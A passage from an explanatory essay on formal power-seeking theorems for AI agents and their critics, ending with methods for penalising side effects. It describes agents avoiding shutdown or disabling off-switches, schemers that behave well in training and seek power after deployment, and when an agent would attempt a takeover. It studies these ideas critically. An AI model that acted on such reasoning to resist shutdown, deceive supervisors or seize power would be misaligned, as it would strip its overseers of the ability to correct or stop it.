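When all rewards are independent and have the same distribution, permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The orbit then contains only that distribution, so a result about "most" distributions in the orbit applies to it. This is why A has more POWER than Off under uniform rewards.

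Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It assumes that the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. It has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, on average over next states, for most bounded reward distributions.
- If the agent can get from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions (or an action with identical effects), then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, for most reward distributions.

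Both conditions hold at Start, with a as the move to A and a′ as the move to Off. The second condition rules out indirect routes to the same final state. If B is removed from the example and Start has a third move, to a new state C that leads directly to A, an agent heading for A will go through C whenever C's reward is higher than A's. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going to Off is then optimal half the time and going directly to A only a third of the time, even though each move leads to a single final state.

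### Where far-sighted agents end up

A copy has to match visits at each time step. If one place to settle is two steps away and another is three, their visit distributions don't match at any γ between 0 and 1. Such delays shouldn't matter to a very far-sighted agent, and Turner and colleagues remove their effect by taking the limit as γ approaches 1.

The recurrent state distribution of a policy is the limit of its visit distribution as γ approaches 1. It gives the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. With the states ordered Start, Off, A, B, the four-state agent can produce (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and, by alternating, (0, 0, ½, ½). Start and the step in A on the way to B no longer contribute. The inner product of one of these vectors with the rewards is the long-run average reward per step, and a policy that maximises it is called average-optimal.

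Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same state. It applies when D contains a copy of D′ and the agent's other non-dominated recurrent state distributions share no states with those in D or D′. Then, for most reward distributions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′.

Corollary 6.14 covers the case where D′ contains only the option of staying forever in one particular state, and D contains every other long-run option. If the agent can reach at least one other state where it could stay forever, then for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be average-optimal as staying in the first state. The condition about other options holds automatically because D and D′ together include every long-run option.

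Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but varying the reward function instead of using the game's score. A ghost is just to Pac-Man's left. Going left leads to immediate death and one final state, while going right keeps many other final states within reach. Going right is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions. But Pac-Man can still die later after going right, with the game in a different final state, so the result shows only that most reward functions favour surviving the next moment, not surviving for good.

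### What follows for shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies equally to every state where the agent can stay forever. In the four-state example, ending up in Off is not optimal for most reward functions, but the same is true of A and of B. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot could stay forever in the middle of a room. An average-optimal robot will tend not to settle there, although it may well pass through. Shutdown is different only because the agent cannot leave it, so the agent has to avoid shutdown entirely to end up anywhere else.

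In an earlier version of the paper, Turner and colleagues quantified this for a small gridworld from a standard AI textbook. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across its eleven states, then 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid a given terminal state when γ is close enough to 1. They conclude that if the agent will be forced into that state unless it takes preventive action, prevention is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complex the action is.

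That conclusion depends heavily on taking the limit as γ approaches 1. If an agent with γ = 0.9 had to spend 50 steps preventing its shutdown, rewards after those steps would carry only about half a percent of the total weight. If the 50 steps gave less reward than shutdown, shutdown would usually be the better choice. A large enough γ makes the reward lost to any fixed precaution negligible, but a real agent has a particular γ, which may not be large enough.

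Agents avoid shutdown in these models because it usually appears as a single state with no choices in it. The theorems don't treat shutdown differently from any other outcome. If going to Off let the agent choose among three permanent states instead of one, those three would outnumber A and B, and shutdown would be average-optimal for three in five reward functions, assuming independent, identically distributed rewards.

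### How exact the symmetry must be

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact similarity is a demanding condition, and a small change to the four-state example is enough to break it. Suppose that staying in A or in B fails 1% of the time and moves the agent to the other of the two. A policy that stays on then can't keep the agent in a single state forever, so nothing in A or B is a copy of being in Off. None of the theorems applies any longer, but with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the probability that staying on is optimal falls only from 0.65 to 0.647.

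However, the majority no longer holds in every orbit. Consider the orbit in which three states have reward 1 and one has reward 0. If the 0 is in Off, staying on is strictly best. If it is in A or B, Off is strictly best, because an agent that stays on will sometimes be in the bad state. If it is in Start, there is a tie. Off is therefore strictly best for two of the four reward functions and staying on for only one, however rare the failures are. Without failures, each is strictly best for one reward function, and they tie for the other two. The informal lesson therefore seems robust to small asymmetries, but the formal one does not.

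Where no copy exists, which option is optimal more often can depend on the distribution of rewards. The earlier version of the paper contains an environment in which two routes are each optimal for half of reward functions if rewards are uniform. If rewards are skewed towards the high end (cumulative distribution x² instead of x), one route is optimal for about 51% of reward functions at γ = 0.9.

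### When seeking POWER is a detour

Theorem 6.13 concerns where an agent ends up, and its result may not hold for the route the agent takes. In the environment where going north leads to more POWER than going north-east, north is still optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour on the way to two of the three final states.

POWER and the count of reward functions differ here because POWER also depends on how much each reward function gains or loses. For a third of reward functions, going north gives access to a better permanent home. For the rest, it wastes a single step. The average gain is large, but most reward functions still favour north-east. A distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards is the only member of its orbit, so this one example is enough for Turner and colleagues to prove that actions that tend to seek POWER do not always tend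 to be optimal.

The two measures appear to agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with more long-run options then tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. Start is such a fork. The detour has no fork, because the agent can reach two of the final states by going either way.

### Agents that do not optimise

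All of these theorems assume that the agent finds an optimal policy, which trained agents rarely do. But the swapping argument requires only that an agent that chooses to shut down would stay on if the rewards of Off and A were swapped. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) builds a more general theory on this observation.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if the same permutation turns every parameter that makes the first set more likely than the second into one that makes the second more likely than the first. Each parameter that favours the first set then has its own partner that favours the second. So in every orbit, meaning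 all the permuted versions of a given parameter, at least half of the parameters that favour one set over the other favour the second.

Many decision procedures are retargetable. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, four of the six ways to assign them make a fruit the best outcome, so an agent that maximises utility usually survives. An agent that picked the worst outcome would also survive in four of the six cases, because death is the worst outcome in only two. An agent that picked at random would survive two thirds of the time regardless of the utilities. Agents tend to survive here because two of the three outcomes involve survival, so even an agent that pursues its goals badly can show the tendency. A procedure that always chose death would not be retargetable, since no change to the utilities could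 make it choose a fruit.

Turner and Tadepalli also give conditions that guarantee a larger majority. Suppose n permutations each turn every parameter that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and the resulting parameters are all allowed and all different. Then every orbit has at least n times as many parameters favouring the second set as the first. In the four-state example with γ near 1, swapping Off's reward with A's and swapping it with B's are two such permutations. Their results always differ, because the highest reward after Start is in A in one case and in B in the other. This guarantees a majority of at least two to one, which matches the 16 against 8 counted above. At γ = 0.9, the swap with B can fail. If Off has reward 0.95, B has 1 and A has 0, Off is already best, and it remains best after the swap because its reward rises to 1.

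When one side has more outcomes, n can be very large. Turner (2022) states the result in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*: the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the power at stake.

The main example in Turner and Tadepalli is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They consider an agent whose reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible once the agent leaves the first room, because it can then be in other rooms with other items and scores. An agent that picks the best reachable screen will therefore leave the room under most reward functions. The reward functions that make it leave outnumber those that make it stay by at least n to one, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the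 number that don't, rounded down.

Learning algorithms are harder to analyse because one has to know how changing the reward would change the trained policy. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards outside the room could not influence it and it could not be retargeted to leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better and solved the game, probably can be. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will seek power for most settings of the reward. They present the extension to advanced real-world agents as speculation. Their argument makes it plausible that an agent needs a certain competence before it can be retargeted towards distant outcomes. But it doesn't establish that any particular training method has the required symmetry, and it doesn't address whether the rewards people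 choose resemble a typical member of an orbit.

What the parameter retargets also matters. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has five possible actions. If an agent chooses its first action only by that action's immediate reward, then in every orbit at least four times as many reward functions favour some other action as favour climbing down. If climbing down were the only way to survive, this agent would usually die, while one that chose among final outcomes would usually climb down. Turner and Tadepalli think agents that are retargetable only over actions are less concerning, but also less useful.

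## What do the power-seeking theorems show about real agents?

For most permutations of a reward function, an optimal agent in Start stays on. It is tempting to conclude that trained AI systems will resist shutdown and seek power over people. That conclusion needs several premises that the theorems do not supply:

- The model's states divide up the possible outcomes in a way that makes it informative to count them.
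- The goal that a system acquires is like a typical permutation, even though its designers chose the reward.
- The system pursues that goal competently, including in situations unlike its training.
- Staying on, or keeping options open, comes at people's expense.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) presents three challenges to the theorems. The challenges bear on the first, second and last of these premises.

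### Dreamland

Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large group of states that are all connected to one another and that the agent can never leave once it enters. Each state could stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose four Dreamland states replace Off in the four-state example. The agent enters at one of them, and from each it can stay or move to any other in one step. From the next step onward it can have the highest of their four rewards, so with uniform rewards each Dreamland state has a POWER of 4/5, compared with 2/3 at A. As γ approaches 1, staying on is optimal only if the highest of the six rewards is in A or B, which has probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 when there is a single Off state. At γ = 0.9, the probability that staying on is optimal is 0.65 with the single Off state and about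 0.35 with the Dreamland states.

Proposition 6.9 now implies that entering Dreamland by shutting down is at least as likely to be optimal as staying on, for most reward distributions and at every γ. This is because swapping A with the entrance to Dreamland, and B with another Dreamland state, turns every visit distribution that begins with the move to A into one that begins with entering Dreamland.

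Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland into their systems. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a large group of states should count as one, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

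The reply seems right, and it means that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. With k Dreamland states and γ near 1, staying on is optimal with probability 2/(k+2). A designer could lower this to 1% by letting a switched-off machine choose among 198 brightness levels for its standby light. Conversely, if the model splits A and B into ten variants each, and the agent can settle in any of them, while Off remains a single state, the probability rises to 20/21.

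These figures assume independent rewards. An agent that doesn't care about standby lights would give every brightness level the same reward, and all the levels together would count as one state. We can build this similarity into the reward distribution, but the theorems' notion of "most" removes it again by counting every distribution in the orbit equally. Suppose the four Dreamland states share one random reward, while Start, A and B each have their own. The orbit of this distribution has 35 members, one for each set of four states that could share a reward. When γ is near 1, entering Dreamland is more likely to be optimal than staying on for 22 members, and the two are equally likely for 12. Staying on is more likely only for the original distribution, which is also the only one that reflects the similarity of Dreamland's states.

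A more modest argument for shutdown avoidance still holds. Many goals that people might give a machine, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, concern the outside world, and a machine that has switched itself off can do little to achieve them. For these goals, staying on gives the agent a choice between outcomes that matter to its goal, while Dreamland doesn't. But this argument depends on what goals are usually about, which a diagram of states doesn't show.

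### Is a real goal like a typical permutation?

Thorstad next grants the division into states but asks why permuted rewards should matter at all. He uses an environment from Turner and colleagues in which the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can stay in either inner state of the right-hand room but only one in the left-hand room.

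Suppose an agent's reward is 3 for shutdown, 0 in the starting state, 0 in the left entrance, 2 in each left inner state, 0 in the right entrance, and 1 in each right inner state. This agent shuts down. If we swap the 3 with the last 1, it goes right instead, and if we swap the 3 with the first 2, it goes left. The eight rewards have 1,680 distinct orderings, and for a very patient agent, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or 19%.

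But the agent maximises the rewards it has, not the ones it would have if they were permuted. Thorstad therefore calls permutations motivationally inert. Uncertainty doesn't change this, as Thorstad explains in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). If the agent is unsure which reward function is correct, its probabilities already reflect that uncertainty, so it has no reason to permute them.

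Thorstad argues that counting permutations doesn't show which agents people are likely to build, because the model includes neither learning nor training. It therefore doesn't support the claim that an agent with the rewards above would be a lucky accident because slightly different training could have produced one of the many orderings that favour staying on. He compares the agent to a person who meets an old lady and could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values, 18 favour a crime. It doesn't follow that the person only narrowly avoided being a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not make one more likely.

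The analogy is a good objection to relying on the count alone, but it assumes an upbringing that reliably produces decent values. People disagree about whether training does the same for AI systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some reward functions in an orbit than others, and that they usually try to specify a good one. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

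Experiments with trained agents give some idea of how learned goals go wrong. Thorstad cites one by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In another, by Shah and colleagues (2022), an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were abundant kept chopping as fast as possible in new environments and caused deforestation.

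These agents acquired goals their designers didn't intend, but these were closely related to the intended ones, such as collecting keys, which is a step towards opening chests. If this is typical, a random reassignment of rewards is a poor model of how training fails, although a goal close to the intended one could still favour avoiding shutdown. Neither experiment tested the theorems directly, which would mean training agents on many permutations of the same reward and counting how many avoid a shutdown state.

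Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and the model refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence of moral understanding, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own over a long period, since an agent can know what people want and still pursue something else.

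### Counting arguments about training

A related dispute concerns "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training to pursue other goals later. In a report on the subject, the researcher Joe Carlsmith describes a counting argument for expecting them. On this argument, almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. More of the possible systems that earn high reward are therefore schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

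Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all functions that fit those 992 give wrong answers to most of the others. Judging by a count of functions, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, networks trained on this task generalise, because training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit.

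Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agrees with Belrose and Pope and concludes that the counting argument provides essentially no evidence for scheming. In a comment on that piece, a reader objects that the argument's best-known proponents never meant to count functions. One of those proponents, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, agrees that counting functions would be invalid, but says that his own arguments count settings of a network's parameters or use a prior that favours short programs.

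Counting parameter settings makes more sense than counting functions, because many settings can produce the same function, and training is probably more likely to find a function that takes up more of the parameter space. Turner accepts this, but thinks nobody understands the parameter space well enough to say whether schemers take up more of it than other systems.

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions, so a network that learns to add is not a counterexample. But using the theorems to predict what trained agents will do raises a similar problem, because the prediction depends on how often training produces each goal. Turner makes this connection when he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" for having written two papers on them, the same two that contain the theorems.

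### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner mainly objects that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions reasonably describe what a trained agent wants, and that this assumption is sometimes roughly true, as in chess.

In May 2023, Turner added a harsher note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that had introduced the theorems to a wider audience. Turner now considered the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner also warned that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and expected it to harm the intuitions of researchers who relied on it.

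Turner argues that reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network during training. The trained network may behave in ways that earned reward without representing the reward or trying to maximise it. If so, the optimal policy for the training reward may poorly predict what the network does in a new situation. In the 2024 essay, Turner regrets that confusing reward with the network's goal led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems.

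Turner has not retracted the mathematics and still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. Turner considers the later work with Tadepalli more applicable to real training because it does not assume optimality. Applying that work to trained agents still requires a link between reward and the agents' goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

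The 2024 essay is also narrower than its title suggests. Its argument about scheming covers language models given ordinary pretraining and light reinforcement learning from human feedback. Turner excludes systems deliberately trained as autonomous agents, and he lists people turning AI into such agents among the remaining dangers.

### Goals that fit the training data

An agent's training may not determine what it will do in a new situation. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) uses this to extend the theorems to trained agents. It assumes that an agent's goal is drawn at random from all the reward functions that agree with the rewards it received in training. The agent then has to choose between shutting down and staying on in a new situation.

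Krakovna and Kramár swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, one the agent can keep returning to. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap leaves all its training rewards unchanged. In their model, the agent visits the shutdown state only once but can collect the recurrent state's reward repeatedly. If γ is high enough, the swap therefore turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. This satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's retargeting condition for the goals that fit the training data.

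In the four-state example, the probability that the agent stays on depends heavily on what training covered. If the agent has never visited Off, A or B, and its learned rewards there are independent and uniform, this probability is 0.65 at γ = 0.9, as before. It rises to 0.90 if the agent has learned in training that A's reward is 0.9, and falls to 0.45 if it has learned that A's reward is 0. If training included Off, with a reward of 1, the agent never has a reason to prefer staying on, because no other state can have a higher reward. The argument is therefore strongest when shutdown is unfamiliar, and designers can weaken it by making shutdown a well-rewarded part of training.

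As in Dreamland, the strength of the result also depends on a modelling choice, here whether Off lasts forever or gives its reward only once. If Off lasts forever, the probability of staying on is 0.65, whether rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. If Off gives its reward once and nothing afterwards, the probability rises to 0.996 for the first range but only to 0.74 for the second, because an agent facing a future of negative rewards would rather stop.

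Belrose and Pope's objection also applies to Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that the agent learns a random compatible goal, because training might strongly favour some goals over others that fit the same data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think training could favour dangerous ones. A policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. After deployment, it could recognise that its situation had changed and seek power more openly.

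If this mechanism operates, good performance in training offers little protection. But the argument assumes a policy that already has misaligned goals and can tell when supervisors are likely to punish it. It therefore explains how training might preserve such goals more convincingly than how they arise.

### From staying on to taking over

An agent could avoid shutdown without harming anyone. Thorstad therefore accuses defenders of the theorems of premise shifting. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity needs to show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. Money is useful for most people's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

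Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could switch off an AI that was trying to take over, and that it is not a reason to think an AI would try to take over.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open and to stop humans from using those resources to limit its options. But an agent can value options without wanting them whatever the consequences. The second is that agents seek POWER and that this is dangerous in itself. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, which is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when or why POWER-seeking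 policies disempower others.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks which means an agent would tend to choose, given few assumptions about what it wants. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds three tendencies: preserving options, preserving the agent's current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow doubts that disempowering people follows from any of these. It might reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer other agents to interact with. An agent that tended to make its options as secure as possible would have a stronger reason to remove anyone who might interfere, but that is not the same as tending to preserve options.

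Gallow also warns that a definition of power can make its link to goals trivial. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. Tarsney (2025) accepts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that some of his own results are elementary, but thinks they capture something true about power.

Tarsney replaces the MDP with a decision tree that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The set of available lotteries corresponds to F(s), and one position gives more power than another if its set is larger in some sense. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible utility functions positive probability, and almost never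 produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

| How the more powerful position's set compares | Chance that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Contains the other set and more | Above 1/2 |
| Contains the other set strictly inside it | 1 |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | At least 1/2 |
| Contains a relabelled copy strictly inside it | Above 1/2 |

"Strictly inside" means that the agent could start from any lottery in the smaller set and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction. It can therefore always move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which is why the choice in the second row is guaranteed.

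Tarsney's relabelled copies correspond to those in Turner and colleagues' theorems. If Off, A and B are the final outcomes, the choice at Start falls under the third row. An agent that stays on can mix A and B in any proportion but cannot include any chance of Off, so the set of mixtures available to it has no interior. The result in that row guarantees only even odds of staying on, but here the agent stays on with probability 2/3 if there are no ties.

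In other cases, the odds are even. Tarsney considers a choice between a single lottery with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) for three outcomes and a menu that contains (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The menu's first lottery is a relabelled copy of the single lottery, and its second is an extra option. But an agent prefers the single lottery whenever it likes the first outcome better than the second, and the menu whenever it likes the second better, so the extra option never changes which it prefers.

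Often none of the four relations applies, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could cover these cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent tends to prefer therefore depends on how easily such agents are satisfied.

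Real choices often involve trade-offs of this kind, so Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour poorly in a world where many agents hold each other in check. Power becomes a better predictor when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every agent in the model would find that attractive, but would not take every risk to get it. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, a successful takeover gives 1 and a failed one gives 0. An agent that expects 0.9 without a takeover would attempt one only if its chance of success were above 90%, while an agent that expects 0.2 would accept any chance above 20%.

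Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like randomly generated goals. Treating all outcomes alike also raises the Dreamland problem again, because someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In one of his examples, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, but Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would then be useful for most goals.

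## Can side effects be measured as futures the agent has closed off?

A robot earns reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function doesn't depend on the vase, so the optimal policy knocks it over. The designers could penalize broken vases, but they would then also have to penalize scratched floors, credit cards kicked under the fridge (Turner's example), and other side effects too numerous to list.

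A more general approach starts from why people object to side effects. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which it is intact, and someone may later want one of those futures. The remaining futures are represented by F(s), the set of visit distributions open to the agent from state s, so one can try to measure a side effect as a change in F(s).

Forbidding all irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. They want it to break the eggs but walk around the vase, so they subtract a penalty from the reward:

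r(s,a) − β d(next state; baseline state).

Here d measures how far the agent's next state deviates from a baseline state, which is roughly how things would otherwise have been, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized relative to reward. A large reward for making the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking a few eggs, but the second or two saved by walking into the vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

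### Three measures of lost futures

The simplest choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking ninety-nine others. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state y and not only the baseline. Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to reach y from s. The reachability of y is

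R(s;y) = max E[γᴺ], over all policies.

If the agent can stay in y once it gets there, R(s;y) is also the largest share of visits that any member of F(s) has in y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state s′:

d(s;s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′;y) − R(s;y), 0), summed over all states y.

Suppose that in the four-state example, doing nothing in Start leads to A. From A, the reachability of A is 1 and the reachability of B is 0.9. If the agent goes to Off instead, it loses both, so the penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475. If the agent moves from A to B when the default is to stay in A, then A is only one step away, so the penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025.

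Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions r₁ to rₖ. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it. Write Mᵢ(s,a) for the largest value of f·rᵢ among the futures in F(s) that begin with action a, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent then maximises r(s,a) − λ c(s,a), where

c(s,a) = (1/k) Σ |Mᵢ(s,a) − Mᵢ(s,∅)|, summed over the auxiliary rewards.

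(The original version uses values, which are Mᵢ/(1−γ), and divides the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.) With many auxiliary rewards drawn uniformly from [0,1], and A again the default at Start, the penalty is 0.293 for going to Off but only 0.03 for moving from A to B, because the agent can undo that move.

The absolute value matters here because one has to compare the maxima one by one, not just their total. Going to Off lowers the average maximum by only 0.135, because Off is better for some auxiliary rewards and their gains offset part of the losses. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about empowerment. If an agent destroyed a dish of sushi and put a vase in its place, it might be able to reach as many states as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the damage.

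The third measure comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They assume that the agent will get another task in the same environment once the current one ends, and that this task will be to reach some state y, with every state equally likely. At each step before the end, the agent receives an extra reward for being ready:

(1−γ) β (1/|S|) Σ R(s;y), summed over all states y.

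The factor 1−γ is the chance that the current task ends at that step, and it becomes 1 when the task really does end.

This causes a problem when some futures would be lost even if the agent did nothing. Suppose that doing nothing in Start leads to Off. The average reachability is 0.475 at A and 0.25 at Off, so the extra reward favours A and rewards the agent for preventing what would otherwise happen. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and is now in state s′. The real agent gets credit for reaching y only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, this replaces R(s;y) with the smaller of R(s;y) and R(s′;y). The average is then 0 at A and 0.25 at Off, so the agent no longer gains by avoiding Off. If A is the default instead, the averages are 0.475 at A and 0 at Off. The gap of 0.475 equals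 the relative reachability penalty, and the two methods give the same incentives in deterministic environments.

### Which penalties fit the linear program

Each Mᵢ is the solution of a small linear program over visits, and it depends on the environment and on rᵢ, not on the policy the agent ends up with. After solving these programs one has a fixed table c(s,a), and planning with AUP means maximising

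Σ x(s,a) [r(s,a) − λ c(s,a)]

over the same occupancy polytope as before. As Turner and colleagues put it, the AUP reward simply defines a new MDP.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 per step in Off and B, and 0 elsewhere. Without a penalty, going to Off scores 0.9 and going on to B scores 0.81. The agent moves to Off once, at step 0, with an occupancy of 0.1, so the penalty subtracts 0.0293λ. On the way to B, the penalty subtracts 0.09 × 0.03λ = 0.0027λ. Going on to B scores higher once λ exceeds about 3.4.

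A penalty that compares the current state with the starting state can also be written as a table indexed by s and a, since the starting state never changes. So can the future-task reward without its filter, which depends only on the agent's current state. But if the baseline runs alongside the agent from the start, the baseline state s′ changes with time, and the agent can face different penalties for being in s at step 3 and at step 7. The occupancy x(s,a) adds those two visits together, so no such table can assign the right penalty to both.

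The remedy is to enlarge the state to the pair (s,s′) and count visits to pairs. Planning is then a linear program again, but an environment with a thousand states can have a million pairs. The pairs are needed only because of the truncation at zero, the absolute value or the filter. If the penalty were a plain difference between the agent's average and the baseline's, the baseline would contribute the same amount to every policy's penalty and could be left out.

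### What to compare with

Each of the three usual baselines creates its own bad incentive. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with the starting-state baseline using a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves towards a hungry customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this interference. Under the definition in their 2020 paper, an incentive to interfere exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. The paper proves that the filtered future-task reward never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment.

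Comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start avoids interference, but it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. For example, an agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized for the lasting difference if the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

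Turner and colleagues addressed this with the stepwise baseline, which compares the effects of the agent's latest action with what would follow if it had done nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The baseline can also understate the effect of avoiding shutdown. If the agent will still be able to disable its off-switch at the next step, the best future after doing nothing is almost as good as the best future after disabling it now. In Turner and colleagues' example, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would make it 1/(1−γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996.

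One can catch delayed effects by simulating many steps of inaction, both after the action and after its omission, and comparing the results. The 2020 paper gives a case where this still fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the baseline should run from the start after all.

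But that brings back offsetting, because closing the door is a desirable form of it. In both cases, the agent restores what would have happened without it. Comparing states can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in whether the effect being undone was the purpose of the task. Saving the vase from the belt was the purpose, while endangering the other vase was not.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor default. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. A driver measured against that default could spill coffee all over the car without penalty.

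### Results in gridworlds

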